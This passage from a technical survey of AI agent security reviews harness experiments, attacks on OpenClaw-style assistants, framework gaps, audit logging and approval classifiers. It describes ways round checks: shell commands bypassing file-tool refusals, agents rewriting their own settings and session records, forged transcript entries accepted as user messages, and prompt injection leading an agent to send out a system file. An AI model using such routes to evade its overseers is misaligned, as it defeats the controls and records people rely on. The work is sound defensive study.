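The thirteen experiments focused on cases where the documentation didn't show whether code or a prompt enforced a limit. Li and colleagues used fixed versions of Claude Code (2.1.289), Codex CLI (0.160.0) and Gemini CLI (0.62.0). Each run began in a new container with no internet connection, and all three products used the same model, gpt-6.1-sol. The researchers tested the default permission mode, a looser mode called "edits", and "bypass", in which the agent works without the usual approvals.

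In a scripted run, a script issued tool calls in place of the model, which shows whether the harness would stop an action whatever the model chose. In a real-model run, the model received a task and decided what to do, and the researchers repeated each of these tests five times. If a risky action succeeds in a scripted run but never occurs in a real-model run, the model avoided it but the harness would have allowed it.

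Five repetitions can't establish that something always happens. If an action occurs in all *n* runs, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, is *n*/(*n* + 1.96²), or 0.57 for five runs. An action that a model takes only 57% of the time would still occur in all five runs about 6% of the time. Li and colleagues therefore report only that they saw no exception in five runs.

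The tests checked the container's files and processes because an agent's own account could be wrong. One tool reported that it had deleted something when the harness had refused the command. The first forged session record was in the wrong format, and all three products ignored it. Without a further test in the right format, the products would have seemed to be protected against forged records.

### File and network checks

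In bypass mode, Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the project folder, while the file tools of Claude Code and Codex CLI allowed it. In all three products, however, a shell command could write there. In all five Gemini CLI runs with a real model, the model wrote the file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had refused. This matches the theoretical prediction that a check on one tool will block an operation in that tool while the same operation succeeds by another route.

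The stricter modes gave better results. Codex CLI's kernel sandbox and Claude Code's approval prompt both enforced the permission boundary in the default and edits modes, though the prompt's protection depends on the person answering it.

Network checks had the same gap. The built-in web tools in Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked which server they were contacting, while Codex CLI had no built-in web tool, so its model used the shell. In all three products, a shell command could reach an internal server. A company relying on the web tool's check to keep an agent away from internal systems would therefore also need to restrict the network itself.

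### Settings, notes and session records

Li and colleagues found that all three agents could write to their own settings files in bypass mode, and that Gemini CLI's agent could also do so in edits mode. They didn't test whether the products applied the changes. If the products do, an agent could loosen the rules for its next session.

Coding agents also keep notes that the harness loads at the start of later sessions. In all three products, the harness loaded the agent's notes as instructions in the next session, and it loaded notes in the user's personal file in every project. Deleting the notes file left a copy of the text in the session record.

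The session record, or transcript, holds the conversation and tool results that the harness uses to resume earlier work. In bypass mode, the agents in Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own records. Gemini CLI blocked this, but the researchers attribute the block to a general filter on commands, not to protection of the record. When the researchers added a forged entry in the correct format, each product checked its format but not its origin, and loaded it as a message from the user in eight of eight runs.

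This makes the session record poor evidence of what an agent did and lets anyone who can edit the file add instructions. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping current approvals and the audit log in a separate store that the agent can't modify, partly because undoing an agent's work can also remove entries from the session history.

None of the products restored a session's earlier permission mode when resuming it, so a session that had run in bypass mode didn't automatically regain that authority.

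In all 15 runs, material that an agent fetched also stayed in the session record after the task ended. In the dinner errand, the record could contain every message that the search returned, including those unrelated to Maya.

### Sub-agents and background tasks

A coding agent can start sub-agents to work on parts of a task. Li and colleagues tested whether a sub-agent could write outside the project folder in each product and permission mode. In all 45 runs, the sub-agent could do so exactly when its parent could. Claude Code's documentation describes sub-agents as having independent permissions, but in these runs they had the same authority as the parent.

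The experiment covered only file writes. If other permissions work the same way, an assistant that starts a sub-agent just to search for Maya's message would also let it change the calendar. Delegation would then not reduce authority, even though a sub-agent's narrow job is a natural opportunity to do so.

Stopping a background task was unreliable. Claude Code reported that it had stopped the task and removed it from its list, but the process kept running. Codex CLI stopped the right process, and Gemini CLI had no tool for stopping one. A user who relies on Claude Code's stop command could therefore believe that an unwanted action had ended when it was still running.

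The products also differed in how they labelled a sub-agent's report. Claude Code rewrote a forged sender's name, and Gemini CLI marked the whole report as data, so neither forgery could pass as a real label. In Codex CLI, a forged label looked the same as a genuine one. The researchers didn't test whether the forged label would change how the parent model acted.

### Models that approve actions

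Claude Code's auto mode and Codex CLI's reviewer each use a model to decide whether to allow an action. Li and colleagues tested each product with five kinds of simulated model failure, including invalid text, a server error and no reply. Both products blocked the action in every case, after one to three minutes of retries.

With a working model, Codex CLI's reviewer approved all 30 harmless actions. Claude Code's monitor received 15 harmless actions and approved 14. It refused the other as "irreversible local destruction", although the action affected only a test file, and told the agent it could try another tool. Fifteen actions are too few to estimate the error rate of Claude Code's auto mode, because the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 30%.

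These tests show that the monitors fail safely. They don't show whether the monitors resist manipulation, because the researchers never tried to make one approve a harmful action. Both monitors read the action's text, which the agent writes. Codex CLI's reviewer also reads tool results and the agent's justification, and it stores its verdict in a file that the agent can change. Each check used about 6,000 input tokens in Codex CLI and 30,000 to 180,000 in Claude Code.

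### What the harness prevented and what the model chose

The table compares tests on which the products differed. For the rows where the model decided the result, earlier scripted runs had shown that none of the three harnesses would block the access.

| Test | What decided the result | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File tool writes outside the project in bypass mode | Harness | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
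| File tool overwrites a newer edit by someone else | Harness | Refused | Allowed | Allowed |
| Agent stops a background task | Harness | Reported success, but the process continued | Stopped it | Had no tool for this |
| Sub-agent forges a sender's name | Harness | Rewrote the name | Left it looking genuine | Marked it as data |
| Agent contacts an internal server | Model | 0 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |
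| Agent prints a secret from another process | Model | 4 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 runs | 0 of 5 runs |

In the real-model runs, Claude Code's model never tried to contact an internal server, so those runs alone don't show whether Claude Code blocks such access. Gemini CLI's harness let its model read the secret, but the model hid it before printing its answer.

The same model behaved differently in the three products, probably because each gives it different standing instructions and tools. Li and colleagues didn't test these causes separately. Whatever the reason, such good behaviour could disappear when a company changes the model or rewrites a prompt, even if its permission rules stay the same.

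The model often avoided mistakes that a missing check would have allowed. All three products let a shell command overwrite a newer edit, but the model preserved the other person's changes in all 99 valid real-model runs, either by rereading the file or by appending to it. The model also avoided using a false date from a note in all 30 runs because it checked the system clock.

The model was less careful with tools, and accepted a tool's false time in all 15 runs. If an assistant got the wrong date from a tool, it could misread "next Friday" in Maya's message and add the dinner to the wrong week without breaking any permission rule.

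### Four OpenClaw-style assistants

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own computer, receives requests through messaging apps and can install third-party skills, which are packages of instructions that may include programs. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch and colleagues tested OpenClaw and three related assistants in May 2026: IronClaw, which emphasises security; Nanobot, which has a small codebase; and Nvidia's NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a container.

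Pirch and colleagues designed 16 attacks, each carried out through a malicious skill or a message to the assistant. They restored a clean virtual machine before each test and used kernel monitoring to check whether the attack had reached its goal. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. They used the recommended default settings but turned on Nanobot's optional sandbox, as its documentation advises.

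| Area under attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running tools and new programs | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation between users, skills and memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandbox around files, secrets and settings | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Outgoing messages and web requests | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
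| Logs and security audits | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| All successful attacks | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

The totals leave out attacks that didn't apply because the assistant lacked the relevant feature. Seven attacks succeeded against each of IronClaw and Nanobot, but four of the 16 didn't apply to IronClaw and only one didn't apply to Nanobot. Some of IronClaw's protection therefore came from lacking features that the attacks target.

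Sandboxing made the clearest difference. All five attacks in the sandboxing group succeeded against OpenClaw, which had no sandbox by default, while only two of 15 succeeded against the other three assistants combined. NemoClaw's container surrounds the whole assistant, so it protected much of the computer but did not separate the people who shared the assistant, and every attack that tested this separation succeeded.

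None of the four prevented one user from getting another's data or stopped the assistant from sending unauthorised messages. For someone who lets friends or colleagues message their assistant, these failures may matter more than access to its program files.

The main tests used the model qwen3.5-122b-a10b. Pirch and colleagues repeated the attacks on OpenClaw and IronClaw with other models and concluded that the choice of model made little difference to a substantial part of them. This held for IronClaw, where GPT-5.5 reduced the number of successful attacks only from seven to six. But on OpenClaw the number fell from 16 to five, although the researchers didn't adapt the attacks to the new model. GPT-5.5, the more capable model, was harder to misuse, but its refusals were not a reliable boundary. In the one IronClaw attack it stopped, it still retrieved another user's secret and then masked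 part of it in the reply.

Other studies of these assistants describe similar weaknesses. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) finds that skills and plugins receive the agent's full privileges when they load, and that the log files are not protected against changes. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) credits OpenClaw's developers with adding several layers of defence, including hardened sandboxes for running tools. It also warns that permissions are set separately for the whole system, each agent, each session and each tool, with complicated rules for which setting takes precedence, so a user can easily write a policy that doesn't do what they intended. The results for default settings therefore describe what an ordinary user would get, and a careful expert could do better.

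### Frameworks that leave the check to developers

Many companies build their own agents with a framework, a code library that handles the agent loop and runs the tools. Mellafe Zuvic audited LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit by examining specific versions of the public code and tracing what happens after the model makes a tool call. The audit found no default check on argument values.

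LangChain and LangGraph find the tool by name, usually check that the arguments have the right form, and then run it. Developers can add a step for human approval, but the default callbacks only observe calls and can't reliably stop one. LlamaIndex asks for approval only if the tool's developer has added that step. Stripe's toolkit restricts the available actions and the scope of the account key, but within those limits it passes on the amount, currency and customer that the model supplied.

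Mellafe Zuvic replaced the model with a fixed output containing a call to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's default code made the change in a simulated payment system, and a companion test gave the same result with LlamaIndex. ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's own hook, refused the same call because the account wasn't on its approved list.

*Delegation Without Trust*, a study of agents that delegate work to one another, independently reached the same conclusion about LangChain and LangGraph, so a misreading of the code is less likely. Neither study shows how many finished applications lack the check, since developers may have added their own. Stripe's remote service could also run checks that aren't in the public code.

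Frameworks can differ in where they enforce permission boundaries. In the file-access tests in *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (2026), LangChain, LangGraph and AutoGen used path checks in code, while a protected version of OpenClaw relied on its sandbox. A developer who moves an agent to another framework may therefore need to rebuild its permission boundary.

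### How far the results apply

Several of the most striking results for the coding agents come from bypass mode, which users have to choose. These results show which protections remain without the usual approvals, so they don't describe the default settings. The researchers also ran every product without its interactive interface, so the tests don't show how a user might have changed the outcome.

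Experiments on 25 mechanisms supported 16 of the original verdicts, made seven more precise and changed two from missing to degraded. Li and colleagues calculate that at least half of the 116 mechanisms would still be rated missing if the untested verdicts changed at the same rate. That is only a rough check, because they did not choose the 25 at random but picked mechanisms that were practical to test and whose documentation left the answer unclear.

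None of the coding-agent experiments measured how often an attacker would succeed. Forging a session record, for example, requires write access to the user's files. The agent has that access in bypass mode, but the researchers didn't test whether a malicious web page or email could cause it to forge a record. Mellafe Zuvic summarises a separate test of 27 models that comes closer to measuring an attack rate. When malicious text presented an unauthorised action as part of the task, 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60.3% of cases on average, and 15 flagship models in 18.9%. These figures count attempts in one author's simulated, single-turn scenarios, so they don't measure the rate of real breaches.

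Results can also go out of date quickly. Before version 2.1.251, a flaw in Claude Code on the Mac let code inside the shell sandbox redirect a file edit to a place outside the project, as rulestack (2026) explains in a post on the developer site DEV Community. Li and colleagues tested a later version, so their results don't cover this flaw or show how earlier versions would have performed.

*Coding-Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes five security notices, published between 13 and 16 October 2026, about related problems in Mistral Vibe, Roo Code, JetBrains's Junie CLI, Z.ai's ZCode and Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK. Each product decided whether an action needed approval by checking something different from what eventually ran. Updates fix the problems in four of the products. Roo Code's developers have discontinued it, so its users have to switch to another product.

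Li and colleagues consider the behaviours they found to be design weaknesses rather than exploits because each requires write access to the user's files. They notified the companies about these behaviours. Pirch and colleagues reported their findings to the developers of all four assistants. Neither group mentions a reply or a fix.

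## Studies of audit logging across layers

Suppose that a week after the dinner errand, the user wants to know whether the assistant read anyone else's messages and whether any text left the machine. The user may not be able to rely on the session record, because Li and colleagues found that agents in two of the three products they tested could rewrite their own session records. Other layers also keep records, but each record covers only part of the errand.

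### What each layer records and omits

The table again assumes that the assistant queries the message database with a shell command and creates the event through the calendar's interface.

| Layer | What its log records | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The request, the model's replies and the tool results it received | Anything a program did without printing it |
| Tool call | The shell command, the call to create an event, their arguments and any approval | What a script did after it started |
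| Application | A new event in the user's calendar, with the account and the time | The message search and the user's request |
| Operating system | A database program running under the user's account, and the message database opened | Which messages the program read, and why |
| Network | Connections to the calendar service and the company that runs the model | The encrypted contents, including any guest list |

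The user can't answer their questions from any single row. A narrow search and a copy of the whole history look the same in the operating system's log, and the tool-call log shows the difference only if it contains the query. The network log may show only the expected destinations even if a calendar invitation carried private text.

Application logs can be detailed. According to Microsoft's documentation, the audit records for its Copilot assistants include the user, the agent's identifier and version, and each file or message that Copilot accessed. They can also show whether Copilot read or changed the item, which policy, if any, blocked access to it, and whether Microsoft detected a prompt injection in it. But the records refer to prompts and responses by number, so an investigator has to find the text elsewhere.

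### What an audit has to establish

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) divides an audit's finding into five parts: the action, its context, whether it complied with a stated policy, who or what was responsible, and how well the evidence is protected against changes. In one example, a log shows that an agent read customer records and then sent an email. It doesn't show that a policy check blocked the first draft, that the agent tried again with different text, or that a person approved the second attempt. Without a record of those events, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the policy or found a way around it.

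Checking a policy against a log has three possible results: the agent complied, it violated the policy, or the log doesn't contain enough information to tell. Nian and colleagues prove that compliance is undecidable if the policy depends on a field that none of the relevant records contains. Recording more events of the same kind doesn't help. For example, nobody can check the rule "create an event only after the user approves" against a log that doesn't record approvals. The proof applies to rules that code can check, not to judgements such as whether an email revealed too much.

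Nian and colleagues recommend collecting evidence before, during and after an agent's work, and they offer some support for each stage:

- Before deployment, a scan of six open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 64% of which involved tools that accepted unchecked input from a model. These are security weaknesses, so they are only indirect evidence about the quality of the projects' logs.
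- During the work, a system called Aegis checked each tool call and signed a record of the decision, with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. It blocked all 48 test attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It recorded which agent made a call, but not the full chain of agents that had delegated the task.
- Afterwards, a method that hides statistical signals in models' output helped identify which agent wrote which text. With all the agents' names removed, it attributed 21–24% correctly, compared with at most about 4% for other methods. That is better than nothing when the logs are lost, but far too unreliable to replace them.

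Nian and colleagues helped develop all three tools, and they haven't completely audited any deployed system. They also propose an "Auditability Card", on which a developer would answer a question about each of the five parts and explain what happens when logs are missing. The card would help buyers compare products, although someone would still have to test the answers.

### Fields that join the records

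To follow the dinner errand from the user's request to the disk and the calendar, an investigator needs at least eight fields:

| Field | Where it usually comes from | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| User | Harness or application | Whose authority the assistant used |
| Agent | Harness or application | Whether the assistant or another program made the request |
| Session | Harness | Which errand the action belonged to |
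| Permission decision | Harness | Which rule or person allowed the action |
| Arguments | Harness or application | Which messages it searched for and whom it invited |
| Process | Operating system | Which program opened the file and what started that program |
| Data source | Harness or operating system | Which message supplied the date |
| Time | Every layer | The order of events |

Time is the only field that the logs at every layer normally include. The kernel's log records a process number but no session, and the calendar service's log records an account but no process number. Even the times can be inconsistent if the machines' clocks differ.

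Many existing logs lack some of these fields. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed agents' logs through a monitor with general safety rules. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. The monitor caught most attack chains but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, partly because it couldn't distinguish approved actions from unapproved ones.

Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) planted failures in simulated logs and then searched for the relevant policy checks. A text search of a plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. A search of the appropriate field in their structured log returned only the relevant record. The researchers wrote the queries and knew what they had planted, so an investigator of a real incident might gain less. Their format also records an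 action's effects, the version of the agent's code and any agent that delegated the task.

The cleanest way to join the layers is to pass an identifier from one to the next. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for tracing requests through software, records each operation as a "span" with a start time, an end time and a link to its parent operation. Its conventions for generative AI cover agents too, so one trace can contain both a model call and the tool call that follows. According to Shah and Kathrotia, these spans include times, the roles of components and tool-call identifiers, but they don't record how trustworthy or sensitive data is, or how often an agent has used an approval.

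A span also exists only if software creates it. An ordinary database program started by a shell command probably wouldn't create one, so the trace of the dinner errand would end before the program opened any messages.

### How AgentSight links model output to system events

*AgentSight* describes a monitor that joins these layers without changing the agent. The monitor uses eBPF to collect two streams of events. One eBPF program attaches to the read and write functions of an encryption library such as OpenSSL, where it can copy the agent's prompts and the model's responses unencrypted. Another records system events, including when processes start, open files and make network connections. To limit the volume of data, AgentSight follows only the agent's process and its descendants.

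AgentSight then uses three signals to link a model response to system events:

1. **Process ancestry.** AgentSight records which process started which, so it can trace a database program back through a shell to the agent.
2. **Time.** It looks for events within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a model response.
3. **Matching arguments.** It compares file names, web addresses and commands in the response with the arguments of later system calls.

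In the dinner errand, the model's response might contain a shell command with the path of the message database. If a descendant process of the agent opened that path 200 milliseconds later, all three signals would link the file access to that response. AgentSight could then put the request, the command and the opened file in one trace. A second model reads the trace and assesses whether the actions fit the task.

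The researchers measured the monitor's overhead with Claude Code on three programming tasks, running each three times with AgentSight and three times without it.

| Task | Time without AgentSight | Time with AgentSight | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand a code repository | 127.98 seconds | 132.33 seconds | 3.4% |
| Write code | 22.54 seconds | 23.64 seconds | 4.9% |
| Compile the repository | 92.40 seconds | 92.72 seconds | 0.4% |

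The average overhead is 2.9%, which supports the paper's claim of less than 3%, although two of the three tasks exceeded 3%. A model's response time can vary by several seconds, and three runs aren't enough to separate this variation from the time added by monitoring. The results make a large slowdown unlikely for this kind of work, but they don't give a precise figure.

The researchers tested AgentSight on prompt injection by asking an agent to download and build a program. The project's instructions led the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt, and the agent then sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, from the page visit to the outgoing connection. The second model gave the trace a high attack score because the actions didn't fit the stated task.

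This shows that the trace can make an attack easier to recognise. It covers only one attack and no comparable set of harmless tasks, so it doesn't provide a detection rate. Like other judging models, the second model can also be manipulated by the text it reads. Longer tasks can still produce a lot to read. In a separate test with six coding agents, 3,153 events remained after merging.

### Why a link is not proof of cause

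*AgentSight* describes its signals as enough to "definitively establish causal relationships", but its implementation section more accurately calls the linking "heuristic".

Process ancestry is the strongest signal for linking a model response to a file access, because the kernel detects when one process starts another. But if an agent runs two tool calls at once, both may have the same parent process, so ancestry alone can't show which response led to which access. Timing is a weaker signal. A script that searches messages for ten seconds will open files long after the time window for matching them to its response has closed, and its later actions may fall just after an unrelated response. Arguments can also mislead, because two responses may mention the same file, or a script may assemble a file name that never appeared in any response.

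A harness could remove some of this uncertainty by attaching the tool call's identifier to each process it starts, much as ActPlane attaches labels that child processes inherit. The kernel's record would then include that identifier directly.

Even a correct link wouldn't explain why the model made the call. Suppose the assistant reads Maya's reply and a stranger's email, then forwards recent messages. The trace can show that the stranger's email entered the prompt before the model requested the forwarding. To test whether that email caused the request, an investigator would have to rerun the task several times with the email and several times without it, because the model's choices vary. The original model and data may no longer be available, so investigators will often have to settle for a well-supported explanation.

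### State-transfer auditing

An agent can act on information it received days earlier. If it saved a false instruction in its notes, a log of today's tool calls may show the resulting action without its source. In their paper on long-horizon agents, Shah and Kathrotia propose recording every transfer of information between the prompt, the session history, the agent's long-term memory and the outside environment. They identify eight kinds of transfer:

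| Transfer | What can go wrong | What the harness should record |
|---|---|---|
| New information enters the prompt | A stranger's email contains an instruction | The source and a trust label |
| Rules, tools and memories load | A written rule has no control to enforce it | The items loaded and the control for each rule |
| The harness shortens a conversation | The summary drops a limit set by the user | The limits kept and dropped |
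| The agent saves a memory | The memory contains an attacker's text | The text's source and who saved it |
| The agent merges memories | The new note omits restrictions on its source | The original notes and their authority |
| The agent acts | It uses one approval several times | The arguments, the approval and how often it has been used |
| The harness restores an earlier state | Some of the abandoned work remains | Identifiers for every part of the restored state |
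| The agent delegates a task | The sub-agent receives false information or excessive permissions | The information and permissions passed on |

Some of these failures are common in tests of the individual steps. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which merging memories removed the restrictions on a source in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. In another study, a model server kept temporary data from work the harness had abandoned, and this data changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. The abandoned text was no longer in the request, so a conventional log of the prompt would not show it.

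Shah and Kathrotia built a harness component that records all eight transfers and tested it on 240 multi-step runs. Half were harmless, and the other half contained six kinds of planted faults, such as an instruction with a false source or an approval reused after the harness restored an earlier state. They compared their records with OpenTelemetry's AI spans and with a log of only tool calls.

| Log | Faults detected | False alarms on harmless runs | Faults traced to the correct step |
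|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry's AI spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, exact checks only | 91.7% | 0.0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records with model-based checks | 98.3% | 0.0% | 98.3% |

When the researchers removed the fields that showed where information came from, the share of faults traced to the correct step fell from 98.3% to 48.3%. Removing approvals and the links between restored states reduced it to 65.0%. This is good evidence that the source of information belongs in an audit record. But the comparison favours the new system because the researchers planted faults at the points it was built to monitor. They haven't yet tested it on agents doing live work.

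The exact checks took little time and storage. The median time to record a transfer was 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds for most transfers and 81.6 microseconds for shortening a conversation. The average record was 524 bytes, so a thousand transfers would need about half a megabyte, plus storage for any full text that the records refer to. Logging screen control needs much more space, because an investigator has to see what was on the screen when the agent clicked. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a thousand full screenshots would take hundreds of megabytes or more.

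The design assumes that the harness is trustworthy. It doesn't cover an attacker who takes over the harness or an operator who rewrites the stored log.

### Making changes visible

A log can make later changes visible by linking each entry to the one before it with a hash, a fixed-length code calculated from the entry's contents. Changing even one character produces a different hash, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly find another entry that gives the same one. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a standard function called SHA-256. If *H* is the function and *eᵢ* is entry *i*, the link stored in each entry after the first is:

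    previous_hash(i) = H(e(i−1))

A three-entry log of the dinner errand could look like this:

    Entry 1: searched messages from Maya; previous hash = 0
    Entry 2: rule allowed create_event; previous hash = H(entry 1)
    Entry 3: created event with no guests; previous hash = H(entry 2)

Suppose the assistant had searched everyone's messages, and someone later changed entry 1 to hide this. The hash of the altered entry would no longer match the one stored in entry 2. Replacing the stored hash would change entry 2's own hash, which would then no longer match the one stored in entry 3. Deleting entry 2 or swapping two entries would also break the chain.

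However, nothing follows entry 3, so someone could change or remove it without breaking a link. An attacker who controls the whole log could also alter entry 1 and recalculate every later hash. To detect this, an investigator needs a copy of the latest hash, kept where the attacker can't change it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested changes at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The hash chain alone detected all ten changes of order and nine of ten edits and deletions, missing only those to the final entry. It detected none of the ten "forks", in which someone presents a different but internally consistent history. The researchers detected changes to the final entry by combining the hashes of every 100 events into a single code and storing it. They detected the forks by publishing each batch's code on a public blockchain, where the log's owner couldn't replace it without being noticed.

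Recording an event took a median of 47.6 microseconds with the full system, compared with 20.3 for a plain log. The researchers estimated that publishing the codes for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a cheaper network built on Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. For an organisation's internal audits, they consider a hash chain sufficient if it is kept in storage that nobody can overwrite. The blockchain is useful mainly when two organisations in a dispute have no record keeper they both trust.

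Nian and colleagues rank digital signatures above hash chains on their scale of protection, because outsiders can verify a signature without relying on the original system. Neither method can show that a log entry is true. If an attacker takes over the machine, the recorder may sign and link false entries from then on.

A hash chain also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. If a script reads the message database and bypasses the recorder, the next recorded event links to the previous one. Every hash matches, and the entries still have consecutive numbers because the recorder numbers only the events it receives. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not one of their system's goals. An independent kernel log could expose the gap by showing that the agent's process opened the database with no corresponding tool call. This is a practical reason to keep logs at more than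 one layer, even if joining them requires some inference.

### Missing file access in Copilot's audit log

In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the access appearing in the audit log. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that Korman found the problem by chance while testing another product. An employee could also have deliberately used Copilot to read a file without leaving the usual evidence.

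Korman reported the flaw to Microsoft, which rated it "important" and scheduled the full fix for 17 August. Microsoft didn't assign a CVE, the public identifier for a security vulnerability, because it reserved these for "critical" flaws in services that customers don't have to update themselves. It told Korman that it had no plans to inform customers. According to heise online's *AI assistant*, security researcher Michael Bargury had described the problem at a conference in August 2024, so some logs may have been incomplete for a year or more.

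*Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) reports that, after the fix, asking Copilot to summarise a file produced an audit record that included the file. This independent check covered only one request and couldn't restore the missing entries.

A hash chain wouldn't have revealed this problem, because the missing file names had never entered the log. Pistachio also notes that Copilot's access is supposed to appear as a Copilot interaction, not as an ordinary file access by the user, so an administrator couldn't rely on the usual file-access entry to show what was missing. Organisations without another source of evidence couldn't tell whether a file had not been opened or Copilot had failed to record the access.

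A similar problem affected Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. In *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, Knowles (2026) reports that Datadog's researchers changed an agent's settings and compared the audit log with Microsoft's documentation. Four kinds of documented event were missing, including changes to who could use an agent and to whether it logged conversations. All four appeared after Microsoft's fix in October 2025, but two later became unreliable again. In March 2026, Microsoft's engineers said they couldn't reproduce the problem. Organisations that depend on such logs should therefore test them by performing known actions and checking for the expected records, and repeat the test after updates.

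### The privacy cost of detailed logs

Like the session record, AgentSight's log could keep every message the search returned. Someone who couldn't open the messaging application might still be able to read those messages in the log. The log needs protection for as long as it exists, which may be longer than the user keeps the original conversation.

Detailed records can also create legal exposure. Office 365 for IT Pros cites a warning from the law firm Redgrave that if Copilot's interaction records show it accessed certain files, the other side in a lawsuit might demand those files as potentially relevant, even if Copilot opened them only briefly. An agent that searches broadly could therefore increase the amount of material a company has to review.

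Developers can reduce these drawbacks by separating the evidence that an event occurred from its contents. Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing identifiers as keyed hashes, which outsiders can't easily match to the original values, and keeping full text in an encrypted or access-controlled store. The Agent Flight Recorder encrypts the contents of each event with a separate key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive just those three keys and confirm that the decrypted text matches the chain. This works for a cooperative audit, but if a court orders the company to hand over the key for a whole batch, the recipient can decrypt every event in it.

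Deletion is also difficult, because removing an entry breaks the chain. A company can keep the entry and destroy the key to its contents, but in this design each event's key comes from the batch key, so the company would have to destroy or replace that as well. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this always satisfies European data-protection law, since the remaining details may still identify someone. Nian and colleagues also don't resolve the conflict between keeping complete records and collecting as little personal data as possible.

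### The EU AI Act's logging duty

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires systems that the Act classifies as high-risk to support automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. A personal assistant that only arranges dinner would probably not be classified as high-risk. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, such as data-protection law, provides otherwise. These duties don't apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I. Article 12 doesn't prescribe hash chains or other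 cryptographic protection. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls won't be enough when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or ineffective oversight.

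## Measurements of human approval and surveys of organisations

An audit log helps people investigate an action afterwards, while an approval prompt lets them stop it beforehand. The harness pauses, shows the user the proposed tool call and waits for an answer. The prompt protects the user only if they read it and can tell what the tool call would do.

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code originally read files freely but needed the user's approval to change a file, run a shell command or use the network. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, approval fatigue appeared within weeks, with people giving each request less attention as they saw more of them. Usage data showed that they approved about 93% of prompts. Anthropic's later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate at 97%.

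A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97 of every 100 requests if 97 were harmless. Other figures in the later post are more informative. Users rejected 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of individual requests, though a plan also contains more to disagree with. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules covered any Python or Node.js command, which is almost the same as approving everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which skips the usual approvals.

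Users who read approval prompts can still approve harmful actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of file damage and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. The reports link approval habits to actual damage, but they can't be used to estimate how often approval leads to damage.

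### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a classifier, a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked, replaces most prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three routes for a tool call:

1. File reads and other operations that can't change anything go ahead without a check, as do calls that match a user's narrow "always allow" rules. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to let the agent run any code.
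2. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review them through version control.
3. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project and the start of a sub-agent.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes tool results, where a stranger's instructions would appear. A separate check scans those results for prompt injection and adds a warning to the agent's context if it finds any.

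The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags a call, the second stage reasons about the same information before deciding.

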